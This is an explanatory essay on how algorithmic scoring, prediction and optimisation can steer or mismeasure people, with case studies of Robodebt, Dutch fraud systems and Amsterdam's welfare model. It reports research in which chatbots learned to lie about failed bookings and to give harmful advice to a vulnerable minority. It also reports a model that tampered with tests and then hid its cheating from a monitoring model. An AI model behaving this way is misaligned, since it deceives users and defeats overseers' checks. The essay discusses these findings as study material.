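The rules in these games stayed fixed. A government that optimises its system would keep changing the rewards, and an algorithm can do that separately for each person. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a way to train such an algorithm. The method starts with a model that predicts people's choices, then uses the predictions to train the algorithm to push those choices in a chosen direction.

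In experiments with human participants, an algorithm shifted behaviour towards its target in all three tasks tested: choosing between options that might bring a reward, responding to some signals while holding back at others, and playing a social game.

An invented version of the first task shows how this can work even if the rewards look fair. Suppose Irena presses one of two buttons 100 times, and each button must carry a reward in 25 of the rounds. A program designed to make her press the left button can schedule the right button's rewards for rounds when it predicts she will press left anyway. She never sees those rewards, concludes that the right button rarely gives any, and presses left even more. An inspector who checked only that both buttons carried rewards equally often would find nothing wrong.

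A city could time its bonus points in the same way if it could predict what residents would do next. Such prediction is much harder outside a laboratory, where people do more than choose between two buttons. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a method for detecting whether a schedule of rewards is secretly steering people. An outside auditor would presumably need access to the records to use it, and a government that was steering people would have little reason to hand them over.

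### A chatbot trained to please

Language models can steer people, and may learn to do it without anyone intending them to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the chatbot to produce more of the replies that had earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that had earned a thumbs-down.

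One chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through or suggest the trip was a bad idea. A chatbot giving therapy-style advice learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement.

In the most worrying version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to identify them from clues in their descriptions and gave them that advice, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible.

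The researchers tried two ways to prevent such behaviour. Mixing in examples of safe conduct had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

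Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too. The chatbot that targeted the 2% scored about the same on them as it had before training. An official who buys such a system could therefore see good test results and high satisfaction ratings for a service that lies to some of the public.

However, training a chatbot to win users' approval would not necessarily help an autocrat. In the experiments, the chatbots learned to agree with users' existing political views, even extreme ones. A ministry that trained its chatbot on residents' ratings might end up with one that agreed with dissidents. To produce obedience, the ministry would have to reward something else, such as a fall in petitions, and the experiments didn't test that.

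Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and their chatbots were small even for 2024. They acknowledge that they tested no real users, but cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which similar training taught a model to convince human evaluators that its wrong answers were right. So the basic tendency isn't limited to simulated users, although the targeting of a vulnerable minority might be.

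### Persuasion that has to last

Persuading people to trust an AI may require a new explanation for each decision. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examined what happens when an AI gives people a wrong answer with an explanation designed to make them trust it. How much people trusted the AI on each task depended mainly on the explanation they saw for that task, and little of that trust carried over to the next. Overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before, although some participants trusted it less and a smaller group, whose expectations the explanations matched, trusted it more.

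This result is mixed for a ruler. Changing how the AI explained itself was enough to manipulate people, without any change to its data or code. But a belief that needs a fresh explanation each time is a weak basis for loyalty. Software could keep supplying explanations for years at little expense, but people may get used to the style or stop listening, and a study of a few tasks can't show which is more likely.

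The 2% of users who were vulnerable in the chatbot experiment would amount to 10,000 people in a city with 500,000 adults. If an agent persuaded half of them not to sign petitions, the mayor would see a clear fall in signatures. He would probably not be any safer, because the people easiest to talk out of signing are unlikely to be the ones who organise, and the agent's messages would never reach Pavel, the leaflet printer, who has no smartphone.

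Other differences from real life make it hard to say whether experiments overstate or understate what a government could do. Participants lose almost nothing by pressing a different button, while someone who gives up a political cause may lose friends and self-respect. Participants also have no time to compare notes, whereas Irena and her neighbours would have several months. But a researcher can't threaten someone's flat or job, and a government can send that threat along with the message. To find out whether the messages produce lasting obedience, researchers would have to follow the same people for months after the messages stopped and record what they did as well as what they said.

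## Why scores and predictions lose accuracy once they are used

The experiments were short, but a state that scores its residents will do so for years. Over that time, residents learn which acts count, officials learn which numbers please their superiors, and engineers retrain the software on records that both groups have altered. Metric drift comes largely from these adjustments. Some error is present from the first day, however, because the people a government most wants to find are very rare.

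### A hundred people in a million

Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 who threaten the regime. A test that is right about 99% of threats and 99% of innocents flags 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999 innocents. Only about one in 102 of the people flagged is a real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian base what they call the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" partly on this arithmetic. They add political consequences to the trade-off between false flags and missed opponents. With a low threshold, innocent people resent their punishment and staff get more alerts than they can handle, while a high one gives the ruler a false sense of calm. In China, the choice of threshold now involves regulatory filings. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file key details with the internet regulator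 and update them when the system changes. A major update can trigger a security review.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. They are right in the sense that someone has to choose a threshold as long as a system makes mistakes. But their claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events goes too far. The table keeps the 100 threats and the 99 caught, and changes only the share of innocent people flagged.

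| Innocents flagged (rate) | Innocents flagged (number) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

More generally, let p be the share of people who are real threats, s the share of those threats the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags. The share of flags that are right is then s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)). When threats are rare, about half the flags are right if f is close to s·p, so reaching that level requires a false-positive rate roughly as low as the share of people who are threats. That is hard to achieve but statistically possible.

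A police force could even reach it without better software, by checking all 10,098 flagged people with a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first's. If the second test is also 99% accurate, officers would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people and keep 98 of the threats. At one working day per person, this would occupy about 46 officers for a year. But the errors are usually related. An officer who looks at the same records will tend to make the same mistake, and one who fills in the form and leaves, as officials did in Xinjiang's villages, adds no information.

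Software alone is limited in a different way, by how much a person's records can predict. If one in fifty people with exactly Irena's record goes on to organise a protest, a program that has only that record cannot justifiably put her chance of doing so above 2%. More records would help to tell the fifty apart, but perhaps not by much. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) had 160 teams predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for more than 4,000 American families. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, but the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four. Newer models might do better, and so might a government that reads private messages. Still, software's accuracy at recognising faces is a poor guide to how well it can predict a decision that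 a person may not have made yet.

### Rulers who can live with false positives

The dilemma also arises only if the ruler cares about false positives. A regime with enough cells and guards can set the threshold for detention very low. In Xinjiang, officials had to detain anyone they could not clear.

A system whose flags are wrong 99 times out of 100 can still frighten people into obedience. A resident deciding whether to dissent compares her chance of being flagged if she does, 99%, with her chance if she doesn't, 1%. That gap of 98 percentage points is the same however few dissidents there are, so the share of flagged people who are innocent doesn't affect her decision.

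Deterrence weakens when false positives become common. If police have to fill a quota and detain 30% of innocent people, the gap falls to 69 points, and being cautious protects people much less. Repeated scans can have a similar effect. A system that flags 1% of innocent people each week would flag 41% of them at least once within a year if its errors were independent from week to week. They probably aren't, so a smaller group would be flagged repeatedly and have good reason to think that obedience won't protect them. Weekly scans would also require about 2,400 officers for follow-up checks instead of 46.

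All this depends on what people believe about the system, since hardly anyone knows its real error rates. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the state's pretence of seeing everything the "panopticon bluff". The bluff can make people censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor, but they expect it to fail once people see the software make obvious mistakes. That may be optimistic, because a red health code on the wrong person's phone shows both that the system is unreliable and what the state can do to someone who has done nothing wrong.

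### When people play to the score

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. A measure can stay useful, however, if the easiest way to raise the number is to do what the government wants. For instance, the easiest way to avoid losing points for a drunk-driving conviction is not to drive drunk. Logged clean-up hours are a less reliable measure, because people can get credit for them by signing in and leaving.

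*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game. One player publishes a rule for sorting people, and the other then spends money or effort changing its data to get a better result. One example is the number of books in a child's home, which helps to predict success at school. If schools used it to choose pupils, parents would buy more books, and the number would no longer predict much.

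An invented example shows how a clever designer can respond to this problem. Irena's city wants to reward residents who would volunteer at least 20 hours a year without being paid. The hours that its 10,000 residents would volunteer anyway are spread evenly from 0 to 40, so 5,000 people deserve the reward. Each person gains 10 units of benefit from the reward and loses 1 unit, mostly in time and embarrassment, for each fake hour they log.

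If the city sets the cutoff at 20 hours, everyone who really does between 10 and 20 hours fakes the rest. The reward goes to 7,500 people, a third of whom did fewer than 20 hours. To allow for this cheating, the city raises the published cutoff to 30 hours, 10 more than it actually wants to require. Now only people who really do at least 20 hours find it worth faking the difference, and the city rewards exactly the 5,000 people it meant to reward.

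However, 2,500 honest volunteers now have to fake up to ten hours each to get a reward they had already earned. "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls this burden a "social cost" and shows that it falls hardest on groups for whom changing their data is more difficult.

The city's fix also stops working when some residents can fake hours more easily than others. Suppose half the residents know the clerk, so a fake hour costs them 0.5, while it costs the other half 2. The first half will fake up to 20 hours each and the second half up to 5. With the cutoff at 30, a resident with connections needs 10 real hours and a resident without them needs 25. The city then rewards 1,250 people who don't deserve it and leaves out 625 who do. Moving the cutoff can't fix this, because residents without connections will always need 15 more real hours than those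 with them. Longshan's scheme, which favoured residents who knew the staff, had much the same flaw.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can calculate a nearly ideal rule if the difficulty of changing data follows a simple pattern. If it can follow any pattern, finding even a roughly ideal rule can take an impractical amount of computing. The designer would also have to know how difficult the changes are, and people who fake hours don't reveal how easy it was.

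### Death ceilings

Officials have more control over the records than residents do. In 2004 the Chinese government gave each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on various kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling could hold back an official's promotion.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. If provinces reported honestly, one with a ceiling of 100 should report 101 deaths nearly as often as 99. But the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling in every category of accident. Most of the gap is probably false reporting, because it is hard for officials to control deaths in fires and crashes precisely enough to stay just under the limit.

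Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that passed the safety incentives down to city officials. Because the officials wrote the reports themselves, it is hard to tell whether the roads became safer or the officials hid more deaths. Fisman and Wang found no evidence that provinces well under their ceiling overreported deaths, even though each year's deaths influenced the next year's ceiling and a higher count could have secured an easier target.

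Officials have far more room to misreport "public spirit" or "loyalty" than deaths, which are about as definite as anything a government counts. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials suppress alerts when the central authorities demand stability and inflate threats when they demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software may add to the distortion by overstating its reliability.

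### What the pollution monitors changed

The strongest evidence that technology can stop this kind of lying comes from air pollution monitoring in China. Local officials used to have some control over the readings they were judged by. In the 2010s the central government installed automatic monitors that sent data straight to Beijing, starting on different dates in different cities.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, a common form of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. The air cannot have become a third dirtier on the day each city changed its equipment, so the earlier figures must have been too low. People noticed the higher readings, and online searches for face masks and air filters increased.

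This is a success for a ruler who wants to know what his officials are hiding, and it counts against any general claim that dictatorships can't get good data. Some records in a scoring system resemble PM10 readings, because an electricity meter or a station gate can send data to the capital without a clerk handling it.

The comparison has limits. Officials can still interfere with a sensor, as some in the city of Xi'an did in 2016 when they stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes of air monitors. More importantly, an air monitor measures what the government wants to know, but no instrument measures loyalty. A gate can record that Irena went to a rally but not whether she wanted to. People, unlike dust, can also change their behaviour because they are being monitored. Automation can therefore stop officials from falsifying records without stopping residents from feigning loyalty.

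### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also change the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this "performative prediction" in a paper of the same title.

Suppose 10% of a group of tenants in Irena's city would petition if left alone. The city predicts a rate and harasses the tenants in proportion to it, which makes more of them petition. The actual rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. When the city predicts 10%, it sees 15%. It retrains the model, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the result settle near 20%.

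At that point the model is perfectly accurate, so an auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find nothing wrong. Yet half of the petitions exist only because the city predicted them. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", meaning that it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people don't react too strongly to the predictions. In the tenants' case, the rate settles because each extra point of prediction produces only half a point of petitions. If each produced more than one point, the rate would keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model need not be the best one available. If the city predicted zero and left the tenants alone, its prediction would be ten points too low, but there would be half as many petitions.

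Acting on a correct prediction can make later predictions less accurate. Suppose the software correctly flags thirty people who are planning a march, and police keep them at home. The records then show thirty flags and no protest. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it will rate similar people as harmless and miss them the next year. To avoid this, the police would have to leave some flagged people alone and see what they did, which a nervous government is unlikely to allow.

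### Two districts

Police patrols produce a related error, because police find offences mainly where they look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a department that sends officers to the places with the most recorded crime and then adds what they find to the records.

Suppose police are looking for illegal meetings in two districts. District A has 12 a month and district B has 10. Police start by dividing their patrols equally, and each month they divide them again in proportion to the meetings they found the month before. In the first month they find six in A and five in B, so A gets 55% of the patrols, which matches its share of the meetings. But the extra patrols in A then find more meetings there, and the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by a fifth every month. After a year, A gets 90% of the patrols, although it still has only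 55% of the meetings.

If both districts had the same number of meetings but the old records happened to show 60 in A and 40 in B, the patrols would stay split 60 to 40 indefinitely, and their new findings would keep matching the false imbalance in the records.

Ensign and colleagues' model is a random process that uses all past records, so it changes more slowly, but it still sends more and more of the patrols to one area. Reports from residents slow this down but don't stop it. The police can correct for it by giving less weight to what they find in places they patrol heavily. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, they find 10.8 of A's 12 meetings and one of B's 10. Dividing each number by that area's share of the patrols gives 12 and 10 again. This works only if police still visit B sometimes and keep honest records of where they went.

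The best-known test on real records, *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), simulated the use of a published predictive-policing algorithm with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimates from health surveys suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018), a field trial in Los Angeles, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts. Two of the three researchers helped found the company that sold the software. The analysts may also have been working from the same skewed records, in which case the trial shows only that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts.

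The feedback loop is probably harder for a security service to escape than for the police in Oakland, California. Oakland residents call the police about burglaries, which gives some independent information about where crime happens. A security service lacks this kind of information about dissent because people don't call to report that they have lost faith in the government.

### A censor trained on silence

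People who are afraid also hide what the government most wants to find, so it is missing from the record. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful information its training data contain and the worse its AI performs. The *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted the paper, according to Purdue University.

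Yang tested the idea on censorship. Farrell (2023) describes an early draft of the study in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company he did not name. The model was less accurate where there had been more prior censorship and repression. Its accuracy dropped further during political crises, when people "reveal their true preferences", according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

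A censorship model learns to recognise forbidden speech from examples. If people stop complaining about the police for ten years, its training data from those years will contain very few such complaints. When a scandal breaks and thousands of people complain at once, in words that nobody has dared to post before, the model will have few similar examples to identify them by, so it could be least effective when the government most needs it.

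Adding more Chinese posts made almost no difference, because the people who wrote them were censoring themselves too. Posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where the Chinese government couldn't delete them, helped significantly. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments quietly depend on freer countries for accurate information. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, add that censored and propagandistic text from authoritarian countries also ends up in AI that companies in democracies build.

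It is less clear how far foreign data can repair the model. People abroad discuss different things and use different slang. Law writes that coded speech on Weibo may look nothing like a post on Twitter, and that in simulations, foreign data have not made up for the bias in domestic data. This doesn't contradict Yang's result, because foreign data can help a good deal without removing all of the bias. Law advises Chinese people who post on foreign platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect their puns and code words as training data.

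The propaganda in the data may be as much of a problem as the silence. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that Baidu Baike, a government-supported Chinese encyclopedia, had more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which is banned in China, had 1.3 million. When he asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it praised Mao more in Chinese than in English. A minister who asked a model trained on Chinese data what the public thinks could easily get a summary of his own department's propaganda.

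### How much the silence matters

Yang's study is the best direct evidence that repression damages a government's AI, but it covers one company's model and one task. Language models have also changed since the study's first draft. Developers now train them on enormous amounts of text from many countries, so the training data behind a censorship system may already include plenty of uncensored dissent, which would amount to applying the foreign-data remedy by default. That data would not include newly invented slogans, but human censors can add a new phrase to a list within hours.

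People can also hide their opinions more easily than their movements. Yang's model used only posts, but a government that combines posts with phone locations, purchases and contacts has other ways to notice a change. Some people in Xinjiang switched to older phones to avoid this tracking.

An inaccurate automated censor can also be useful for profiling users. In *How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined a system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but they concluded that its main strength was building profiles of users and sorting information on a large scale. A post that the system wrongly leaves up can still go into its author's file. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion, that authoritarian politics both enhances and constrains what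 AI can do for repression.

### When optimising a proxy goes too far

Metric drift can get worse as the optimiser improves. Suppose an AI agent in Irena's city tries a thousand messages to reduce petitions. Among the first twenty, the message that reduces petitions most might tell tenants whom to call about a broken lift. The lift gets mended, petitions fall, and people are happier. The most effective of the full thousand might send everyone who complains to a form that never loads. Petitions fall even more, but people are angrier than they were before the agent began.

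Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Testing it with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large AI model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of a chatbot's answers. They trained smaller models to imitate the large model from a limited sample of its outputs, then optimised the chatbot to score highly on the smaller models. At first, the large model's scores rose too. Then they levelled off and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

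When the chatbot wrote several answers and the imitator picked the best, the judge's score followed the formula d·(α − β·d). The variable d measures how far the optimisation has moved the chatbot from where it began, α is how much the imitator helps at first, and β is how quickly its errors reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the judge's score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the chatbot is worse than it was before optimisation. Larger imitators with more training data delay the decline.

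*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a decline occurs depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. A harder search for high scores can keep finding better results if very large errors are rare enough, but if they are more common, the highest scores may come almost entirely from errors, with no real improvement. A petition form that never loads could cause a very large error by stopping every petition in the city without resolving a single complaint.

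Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall in methods that pick among a chatbot's answers, and proposed ways to stop near the peak. Finding the peak requires some measure of the true goal, which a company can get by asking a sample of customers whether they are satisfied. Asking a sample of subjects whether they are loyal to their ruler is less reliable, because they may hide their real views out of fear, a problem known as preference falsification.

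Another experiment from 2025 resembles the ruler's predicament. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat by tampering with the tests meant to check its work. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model that read these notes could detect the cheating. The researchers then penalised the model for notes that revealed cheating. A little of this training reduced the cheating, but with more, the model kept cheating without writing about it, and the second model could no longer detect it.

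Programs don't fear punishment as people do, so the comparison is limited. But in both cases, a source of information probably stays useful longer if nobody is rewarded or punished for what it contains. Some authoritarian governments seem to understand this. Farrell mentions that they quietly run opinion polls that only officials see. Officials have less reason to falsify a poll that doesn't affect anyone's promotion or score, although respondents may still be afraid. For the leader to learn of a bad result, someone on his staff also has to be willing to bring it to him.

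## Public inquiries and court rulings on scoring by governments

In November 2014, lawyers told Australia's Department of Social Services that a plan for recovering overpaid benefits did not comply with the law. The department did not pass the advice on, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, went ahead the next year and ran until late 2019. The advice is now public because of a royal commission, an inquiry that can summon witnesses and demand documents.

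Democracies supply the best evidence on entrenchment because their inquiries and courts can make officials explain their decisions under oath. Nobody could make the police in Xinjiang explain why they kept acting on unreliable flags. The governments in the cases below built their systems to save money and catch fraud, not for political control, and Robodebt did not produce a score. The cases are still useful because officials penalised people on the basis of their records, and often continued after they had good reason to stop.

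### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads income from a longer period evenly across fortnights. Officials used these averages to look for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,400 a fortnight for half the year. She has no work for the other half, so she claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,400, or A$18,200. The scheme divides this by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$700 in each one, including those when she was on benefits.

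Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is A$560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$700 a fortnight would reduce it by A$300. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would therefore calculate a debt of A$3,900, although she received exactly what she was entitled to. To prove this, she would need payslips, some perhaps more than five years old.

The average was a proxy for fortnightly income, and it is reliable only for people with steady incomes. People who claim benefits for part of a year often have irregular incomes. The mistake did not require machine learning, and a clerk could have made it by hand, but automation made it possible to repeat it hundreds of thousands of times.

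### Five years from the warning to the end

The Department of Human Services, which ran the robodebt scheme, set out its main features in an internal minute in June 2014. According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the minute did not list the law as an obstacle. The legal advice that November went to another department, which had requested it independently.

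The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Several oversight bodies held inquiries. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions also rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep sending notices to everyone else.

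In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time, five years after the first legal warning.

The royal commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also wrote about how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. Officials in a democracy with a free press had hidden bad news from their superiors or helped those superiors avoid it.

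Robodebt also shows how entrenchment can grow, because each month of collections added to the money the government would have to return if it admitted the mistake. SBS puts the amount recovered at more than A$750 million, from nearly 400,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion, but that figure probably includes debts the government demanded and never collected, since the refunds agreed in 2020 came to just over A$720 million.

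The 2020 settlement also included A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

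The Australian Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. It blames the previous government and says its ministers ignored warnings for almost five years. The Prime Minister had promised the inquiry in his election campaign and had an interest in its result, but his opponents were still in power when the government lost in court.

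### Dutch parents and the tax authority

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a "risk classification model", which the tax authority that runs the benefit adopted in 2013 to pick out applications that were likely to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model had self-learning elements, meaning that it learned from data, and the authority already applied harsh enforcement rules to the benefit. One of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, so two parents in otherwise identical circumstances could get different scores.

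The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Human investigators also chose whom to pursue, so it is uncertain how many of these parents the authority's risk-scoring model selected.

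Much of the harm came from the penalties, because the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. To use invented amounts, a parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of her own costs might have to repay all of it. With a proportionate rule, the same flawed model would have harmed families much less.

Parents complained for years, but this was hard because nobody would tell them what they had done wrong. Staff who reviewed a high-risk application couldn't have told the parent why the model had selected it, because they didn't know themselves. The courts didn't help at first. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law, and a parent who had made only a small mistake could still lose an appeal. Independent courts are therefore not enough to protect people if the judges think the law requires the harm.

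The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, called FSV, which combined signals from its own systems, other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In a later case, the finance ministry had sent a letter refusing compensation to someone on the register. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the letter was a decision that a judge could review, so the ministry could not treat its refusal as mere information.

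### The SyRI ruling

Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined different public bodies' records, such as those on tax, benefits and debts, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state over it. They challenged the law behind the system, so they did not have to find someone it had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because people were not told they had been flagged.

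On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the Dutch legislation on SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how it worked. The state did not appeal.

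The state had to justify SyRI's intrusion, and its secrecy counted against it, so the judges did not have to show that the system's flags were inaccurate. By contrast, an Australian who disputed a debt had to show that the government's figure was wrong. The SyRI judgment did not ban the use of linked records to look for fraud, and Dutch cities continued to use their own scoring models.

### The model that Amsterdam stopped

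Amsterdam, one of those cities, began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. It would score each welfare application and send those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Caseworkers already made this selection by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

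Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and staff could see how each fact affected the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included people on benefits, and dropped some variables in response to its comments. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued it.

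Officials then tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
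| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears unfair to foreigners in the first three rows and to the Dutch in the last. The city chose the second row as its test because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which nearly closed that gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in the last row grew, and parents became worse off relative to other applicants. When groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can make them equal in every row unless the model is perfect.

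In 2023 the city used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the City of Amsterdam's public register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

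Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced human screening. If it did, the city must have compared the model with human screening from earlier years.

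In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The process was still unfair after Amsterdam cancelled the project and went back to caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought cancelling the project let the city avoid dealing with this problem. He had a point, but the city could at least reconsider its human process without first having to repay anyone.

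### What allowed officials to change course

Appeals did the least on their own. They can help the person who appeals, but in Australia they left the faulty calculation in place for everyone else. They work better if someone has to count and explain the cases the government loses, or if a court can rule on the calculation itself, as the Federal Court eventually did. The SyRI claimants got such a ruling without having to wait for thousands of people to lose money.

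The Amsterdam case suggests that outside testing matters too. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports requested the model's code, documents and data, and the city agreed at once. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over personal records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce a few of its own earlier results. They still got much more than they were used to, having fought for over a year to get this kind of material in other investigations.

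In Rotterdam, journalists used a records request to test a welfare fraud model that the city had used since 2018, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe. They found bias against women, parents and people who did not speak Dutch as their first language. The city told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency also said it had never audited its model for bias.

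Officials also need to be able to admit failure without ruining themselves. Groot Wassink could do so because the system was still a pilot, the caseworkers still had their jobs, and the city had defined success beforehand. He said that a strongly biased pilot would have been very hard for him to defend, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. After the childcare scandal, continuing probably looked riskier to him than stopping. In Australia, officials who spoke up would have jeopardised savings that ministers wanted, and later would have had to admit that the government owed people hundreds of millions of dollars.

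Amsterdam had nearly all of these differences at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Its decision was also easier because its model performed poorly even at saving work. A biased model that saved €50 million a year would have tested the city's principles more.

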